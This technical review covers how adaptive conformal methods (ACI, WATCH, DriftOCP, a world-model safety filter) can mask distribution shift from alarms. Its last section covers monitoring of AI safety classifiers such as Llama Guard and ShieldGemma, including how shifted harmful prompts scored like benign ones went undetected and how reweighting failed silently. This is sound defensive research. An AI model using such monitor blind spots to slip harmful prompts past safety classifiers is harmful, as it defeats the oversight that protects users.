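A delivery robot would rarely finish a crossing if it retreated to the kerb at every small change in pedestrians' behaviour, but it would be dangerous if it kept adapting after its camera failed. Several recent designs therefore combine adaptation with an alarm. This creates a problem because adaptation reduces the misses that many detectors use as evidence of shift.

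### How adaptation can hide a shift

Suppose the delivery robot runs ACI alongside a betting detector that counts the misses of ACI's discs. If the camera fails suddenly, every finite disc misses, and the detector's bet on a 50% miss rate raises the alarm by the fifth miss in a row, long before ACI has corrected anything. But a detector switched on a minute later would not raise the alarm, because by then ACI has settled into a cycle of one miss followed by about nine infinite discs. Each cycle multiplies the gambler's wealth by 5 × 0.556^9, or about 0.025.

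A gradual failure can go undetected from the start. Suppose the lens fogs up over 1,000 steps, or five crossings, until one forecast error in ten is larger than every calibration error. The right working level falls from 0.1 to 0, by 0.0001 per step. With γ = 0.005, ACI needs an excess miss rate of only 0.0001/0.005 = 2 percentage points to track this fall, so its miss rate never rises much above 12%. At that rate, even a gambler who bets that the miss rate is 15% typically loses money.

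The evidence still exists in ACI's working level, which has fallen to about 0.02 by the end, and in the raw errors. The detector can compare those errors with the original disc from calibration instead of the disc ACI issued. Under the straight-line assumption used earlier for recovery from a shift, the share of errors outside the original disc rises from 10% to 19%. A bet on 15% would then typically raise the alarm after about 800 steps, before the lens has finished fogging.

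Monitoring raw errors brings back needless halts for shifts that ACI has already corrected, so anyone designing a combined method has to decide which changes count as handled.

Models that keep learning after deployment make this harder. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that adjust their own parameters to each new batch of unlabelled data. Such classifiers can collapse to near-zero accuracy with no outward sign. The paper's alarm extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts. It compares the average loss of the adapted models with the loss of the original model before deployment, so the baseline stays fixed while the model changes.

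Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty in place of its loss when true labels are unavailable. Adaptation can change what a given level of uncertainty means, so they use labelled data from before deployment to recompute the cut-off between low and high uncertainty for each adapted model. Recomputing the cut-off cannot help if the adapted model is confidently wrong only on the new data. In that case, the estimated loss stays low and the alarm may never go off.

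### WATCH: reweighting old data until it stops working

If a shift changes only the mix of cases the system meets, the old calibration data can still be useful. Suppose one in ten pedestrians in the calibration data was a child, and the robot moves to a street near a school where half of them are. If children move as they did before, the robot can reuse its old errors and count each child's error nine times as heavily as each adult's. In this kind of change, called *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. Reweighting is unreliable after a *concept shift*, where similar inputs lead to different outcomes, for example because the pavement is icy.

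Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a detector to judge whether reweighting is working. Their method runs two test martingales in parallel:

1. One martingale looks only at inputs, and gains wealth when new inputs no longer resemble the earlier ones.
2. When its wealth passes a set level, WATCH freezes the calibration data and begins to reweight them. It trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, and uses the classifier's output to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become.
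3. The main martingale ranks each new nonconformity score among the weighted calibration scores and bets that the ranks are uneven.
4. If the main martingale reaches its alarm level, WATCH calls for retraining.

Comparing the two martingales also gives a rough diagnosis. If both have risen, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct for. If only the main one has risen, the likely cause is a concept shift.

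If the weights are exactly right and the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, a new score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the weighted ranking, so Ville's inequality limits WATCH's false alarms.

WATCH bets cautiously, since no single observation can multiply the wealth by more than 1.5. With a starting wealth of one unit and an alarm level of 1,000, the delivery robot would need at least 18 steps to raise the alarm, compared with five for the bet on a 50% miss rate.

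In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues predicted outcomes in a US survey of medical spending, with 3,000 test cases and a shift after the first 500. The shift made the cases easier to predict, and ordinary prediction intervals covered more than the targeted 90% of outcomes. An ordinary test martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage near 90% and raised no alarm.

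They also brightened a growing share of test photographs. With slight brightening and more than half of the images untouched, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. At a medium level, with 40% untouched, WATCH's wealth rose but stayed below the alarm level. At the highest level, with 30% untouched, WATCH raised the alarm too. These results are averages over only five runs.

Reweighting did not slow the detection of concept shifts. With the false-alarm probability limited to 1%, WATCH detected them in an average of 116, 190 and 173 steps on three datasets, almost the same as an ordinary martingale. The sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537, 603 and 803 steps. For the delivery robot, however, even 116 steps would be more than half a crossing.

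### The correction to WATCH's theory

The first four versions of the paper stated that the weighted ranks are independent of one another for any data distribution if the weights are correct. The fifth version withdraws this claim and gives a counterexample. Prinster and colleagues found the error after using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory.

The counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they differ, the third equals the second, and if they match, the third is another fair flip. Each rank on its own is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as it should be. But when the second rank is below one half, the third rank averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A gambler who knows this can expect an 8.3% profit on the third bet even though the weights are exactly right, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

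The corrected theorem adds a condition called *bag sufficiency*, which means that the next observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Independent observations satisfy this condition, and WATCH's model of covariate shift assumes independence, so Prinster and colleagues consider their experiments unaffected.

A robot's data would usually break the condition. A pedestrian seen at one, two and then three metres from the kerb is probably walking away from it. If the order is reversed, the pedestrian is probably approaching it, so the same positions lead to a different forecast for the next one.

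WATCH stops adding to its calibration data once reweighting begins, so all later ranks depend on the same frozen sample and are not independent. Strictly, the theorem therefore covers only the first step of adaptation, a further limitation acknowledged in an appendix. Designers can fix this by drawing fresh calibration data for every test case, which is rarely practical, or by assuming that the frozen sample matches the true distribution exactly. With a finite sample, unrepresentative calibration data alone may therefore cause an alarm.

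### What silence means in WATCH

The main martingale's guarantee limits only false alarms. Coverage after a shift depends on the estimated weights, and WATCH has no proof that these are accurate. If the input martingale does not detect a shift, reweighting never starts, and the main martingale acts as an ordinary detector that may raise an alarm over a harmless change. If the main martingale raises no alarm, the system keeps using reweighted sets that may be too small. WATCH also has no fallback, so the designer must supply one for the time between the alarm and the end of retraining.

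Adaptation can weaken the evidence in this design. Prinster and colleagues describe a moderate shift as one that is harmful at first, because the weight estimator has too little data, and benign later. If the main martingale has not reached its alarm level by the time the shift becomes benign, its wealth may fall again without the early failures ever triggering an alarm. This is reasonable for a hospital that wants to know whether its model still works, but it may not be where early failures could hurt a pedestrian.

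WATCH guards against the kind of masking that ACI's infinite discs cause. When a prediction set contains every possible outcome, WATCH scores that step in a way that makes an alarm more likely. A system that kept its coverage only by issuing such sets would therefore tend to trigger an alarm.

Which shifts count as mild also depends on the estimator. In one simulated shift, a simple logistic regression could not separate the old inputs from the new ones, and WATCH raised an alarm. With a neural network as the estimator, WATCH adapted to the same shift and raised no alarm.

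### DriftOCP: discarding old calibration data

DriftOCP, the algorithm by Liang and colleagues, does not reweight old data after a shift. It throws them away. It divides time into rounds of up to 3, 9, 27, 81 steps and so on, and keeps one threshold throughout each round, calibrated on the scores from the round before. Within a round, it considers every stretch that ends at the current step and computes

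|covered steps − (1−α) × length| / √length.

If this exceeds an alarm level σ for any stretch, DriftOCP discards its calibration data and starts again with a round of three steps. It checks every stretch because a distribution can drift back and forth, so too many misses early in a round and too few later could cancel out in the total for the whole round.

The frozen threshold also preserves evidence of shift. Unlike ACI, DriftOCP does not correct the prediction set after a miss, so misses keep accumulating until the alarm or the end of the round.

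### DriftOCP's guarantee and its alarm level

The theorem bounds the expected sum, over T steps, of the gap at each step between the target and the coverage given the past. It therefore bounds the average gap per step, which is stronger than bounding the gap between average coverage and the target.

| Type of shift | Sum of gaps grows as | Average gap at T = 10,000, before constants and logarithms |
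|---|---|---|
| None | √T | 1 point |
| N sudden changes | √((N+1)T) | 2 points for N = 3 |
| Gradual drift with total V | √T + V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | 5.6 points for V = 1 |

Here V is the sum of the changes in the score distribution from each step to the next, where each change is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. Liang and colleagues also prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can achieve better worst-case rates, apart from logarithmic factors.

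Both results allow the distribution to change but assume that the observations are independent, which a robot's successive errors are not. The theorem for DriftOCP also requires a score function trained on separate data. Liang and colleagues give a second version for models that learn from the stream itself. It has similar rates, provided that replacing one training example barely changes the model's predictions.

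The proof uses a very high alarm level, σ = 24√(ln 4τ), where τ is the step at which the round began. In the robot's ninth round, which starts after about 16 minutes without an alarm, σ would be 78. Even if every disc missed, the alarm would take more than 7,500 steps, or about 12 minutes, to go off. Liang and colleagues' experiments used σ = 4, which the theorem does not cover.

With σ = 4, twenty misses in a row raise the alarm. Detection takes about 100 steps when the miss rate jumps to 50% and about 6,400 when it rises to 15%, compared with 14 and 565 steps for the matching bets. False alarms are almost impossible because, at exactly 90% coverage, the threshold of 4 is about 13 standard deviations above zero for any one stretch.

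Liang and colleagues compared DriftOCP with ACI in simulations of 10,000 steps. For ACI they used the direct threshold rule, with three constant step sizes and two that shrink over time. A fixed model made the predictions, while the data followed one of four patterns:

- the noise rose suddenly from 0.5 to 2 and then to 3.5;
- the average outcome drifted steadily away from the forecasts;
- the noise grew gradually;
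- nothing changed.

Large constant steps followed the shifts quickly but made the threshold erratic when the data were stable. Small or shrinking steps kept the threshold steady but adapted slowly, especially after the sudden jumps. No single step size was best in all four cases. DriftOCP's total gap was comparable to that of ACI with the best step size for each case, chosen in hindsight. The simulated observations were independent, as the theory requires, so the comparison does not test performance on the dependent observations a robot would encounter.

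### The steps after a restart

DriftOCP has no fallback, and its safety claim depends entirely on recalibration, so the steps just after an alarm are a weak point. The method keeps the failed threshold for three more steps. It then uses the largest of three new errors as the threshold for nine steps, which covers a new error with a probability of only 75% even if the distribution has stopped changing. These twelve steps hardly affect a sum over 10,000 steps, but they give the delivery robot just over a second of unreliable discs right after the alarm. A designer could have the robot brake on the alarm and resume only after a longer round, but the theorem would not guarantee that it brakes in time.

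If the detector raises no alarm, the wrong threshold stays in place until the round ends. Each round can last about twice as long as all earlier rounds since the last restart combined, so a threshold set after an hour could remain for two more. The next round calibrates on scores from both before and after the change. A slow drift can therefore continue across rounds without ever triggering an alarm, so freezing the threshold protects the evidence only within a round.

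### A safety filter for a learned world model

*When World Models Lie*, by John Cao and Somil Bansal, includes a fallback policy. It is about *world models*, which are learned models that predict what will happen if a robot takes a given action. The world model works with a compressed description of the scene, inferred from camera images.

A *safety filter* checks each planned action with this model. A value function estimates the smallest safety margin the robot can still maintain from the predicted next state. If the estimate is too low, the filter replaces the planned action with one from a safe policy. However, the value function and the safe policy were both trained on rollouts generated by the world model. If the model does not capture that a surface is slippery, the filter can classify a dangerous action as safe with high confidence.

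Cao and Bansal use ACI to make the filter more cautious when the model is wrong:

1. The filter measures the distance between the predicted state and the state it infers from the next camera image.
2. ACI turns these errors into a radius, which cannot exceed a fixed cap.
3. The filter searches within that radius of the next predicted state for the point with the lowest safety value.
4. If this lowest value is at or below the safety threshold, the safe policy takes over.

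The designer computes the cap from recorded trajectories. Each trajectory's score is the error that only a fraction α_traj of its steps exceed. The cap is a conformal threshold for these scores, set so that a new trajectory's score exceeds it with probability at most α_cal. The filter starts with the radius at the cap and can shrink it as evidence comes in.

### What the theorem bounds

For a new trajectory of T steps, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1−α_cal that the fraction of steps with an error outside the radius is at most

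α + α_traj + (max(α, 1−α) + λ)/(Tλ),

where λ is ACI's step size. The proof adds two kinds of miss. ACI's long-run bound limits the steps on which the error exceeds the uncapped radius. The calibration on whole trajectories limits the steps on which it exceeds the cap.

In the tests on a real robot arm, α was 0.2, α_traj and α_cal were both 0.25, and λ was 0.05, which makes the last term of the bound 17/T. The arm runs at 15 steps per second, so a ten-second run has 150 steps and the bound is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.113 = 0.563. With probability at least 75%, the error exceeds the radius on at most 84 of the 150 steps, but the guarantee sets no limit for the other quarter of runs.

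The theorem thus applies to individual trajectories, but it does not guarantee that each episode is safe, because it allows many misses and does not restrict when they happen. It also does not cover two other failures. The value function can be wrong about a state inside the radius, because it uses the same faulty model to predict what happens next. The safe policy can also fail after it takes over, whereas Fallback-Safe MPC guarantees, under its assumptions, that a safe plan remains available. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter reacts to errors after they occur and has no formal safety guarantee.

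ACI's part of the theorem holds for any data, but the cap is valid only if the new trajectory is exchangeable with the recorded ones. An unexpected shift breaks this assumption. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter itself can also break it if the calibration runs did not include the safe policy's recovery actions.

To make a claim about whole episodes, a designer could calibrate the cap using the largest error in each trajectory, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do, and always use the full radius. If ACI is allowed to shrink the radius, the filter becomes less conservative, but the designer can no longer make that claim.

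### The slippery car and the robot arm

In the first test, a simulated car used images to steer past an obstacle. Cao and Bansal trained its world model on 1,500 runs without slippery surfaces, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. When the car entered the zone, prediction errors jumped and the radius grew. The safe policy took over early and steered the car clear.

The car also collided when using three other filters. The first did not adapt. The second relied on disagreement among several versions of the model, which stayed low because they all made similar wrong predictions. The third, the method by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, compares the learned value function with its own updated estimate. Both came from the same faulty model and agreed well enough that the safety threshold did not adapt in time. This is only one test, but it shows why the evidence has to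 come from outside the model.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the model's natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When Cao and Bansal also delayed the camera images or altered the model's time scale, their filter had the highest success rate. The filter based on disagreement had fewer failures then, but it often left the arm stuck. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished, because the normal policy had not learned to resume after an interruption.

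The real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Across 480 runs, the researchers replayed recorded movements that had failed or succeeded, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. With the camera images delayed by ten steps, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. It also prevented many failures when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, twice as long as the other filters but within the 67 available.

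### When the cap hides a miss

In this filter, adaptation usually makes the alarm more sensitive. A larger radius includes worse possible states, which lowers the estimated safety value and triggers the safe policy sooner. If the value function is too optimistic to trigger the switch, the normal policy continues.

ACI can still undercount misses when the radius is capped, because its update compares each error with the uncapped radius, while the filter searches only up to the cap. If every error exceeds both the cap and any finite radius that ACI proposes, then with α = 0.2 ACI settles into recording a miss about once in five steps, because it counts each infinite radius as covered. The set that the filter uses misses at every step. The filter already measures these errors, so a separate alarm for errors above the cap would reveal the misses.

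### Recalibrating safety classifiers after an alarm

The weights used for reweighting can also fail without a visible sign. Jun Wen Leong's *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* shows this for classifiers that flag harmful prompts to AI systems. True labels usually arrive late, if at all, so the paper's detector monitors only the classifier's scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference sample and raises an alarm when the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold set on streams without shift.

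Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of shift, for a total of 800 runs. The detector succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%), meaning it raised an alarm only after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. It never missed a shift outright. In the other 106 runs, it raised an alarm before the shift, on the matching stream, or both. With the shorter window, the average detection delay was 40 steps.

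These results are probably better than a deployed system would achieve. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and all of the reference prompts were harmless, so the detector had to pick up a large change in the mix of prompts, not a loss of accuracy. It raised false alarms on 2% to 9.5% of the streams without a shift, depending on the classifier. When Leong ran one of the classifiers on a more varied mix of harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

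After an alarm, the system reweights its calibration data much as WATCH does. If the resulting prediction set contains both labels or neither, the classifier abstains. The table shows coverage for reworded harmful prompts, with a target of 90%.

| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift, without reweighting | After the shift, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
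| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting helped only DeBERTa. For the other three, the estimator separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, because each prompt's internal representation contains hundreds or thousands of numbers and there were only a few hundred prompts. Every calibration example therefore received the same weight, the lowest permitted, which amounts to almost no reweighting. The system gave no warning, and a common check, the effective sample size, was 300 out of 300, which looks healthy.

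Compressing the representations to 32 numbers partly solved the problem. On a different shift, to harmful prompts from public collections, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, both sets of weights collapsed again. Leong did not test whether compression restores coverage on the other shifts.

Even the successful cases need caution. The calibration examples were all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so this was not a pure covariate shift, and reweighting had no examples of harmful prompts to use. Some of the recovery may come from larger sets that contain both labels, which always include the correct label but make the classifier abstain. Leong did not measure how often this happened. He also tested the detector and the reweighting separately, so the coverage figures exclude prompts that pass through before the alarm.

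No component of this system has a proven safety guarantee. Leong describes the reweighting as a heuristic without a coverage guarantee, and the detector's false-alarm rate is an empirical estimate. If the detector raises no alarm, reweighting never begins, and coverage can remain at the levels in the table's third column.

Recalibration cannot hide a shift from this detector, because it changes the prediction sets without changing the monitored scores or the frozen reference. But the detector can miss a shift if the classifier scores the new inputs much like the old ones. In a small test, Leong used 22 harmful prompts, most of which DeBERTa wrongly scored as safe. Their scores resembled those of ordinary harmless prompts, and the monitor on DeBERTa's scores failed to detect the change in 38 of 40 runs.
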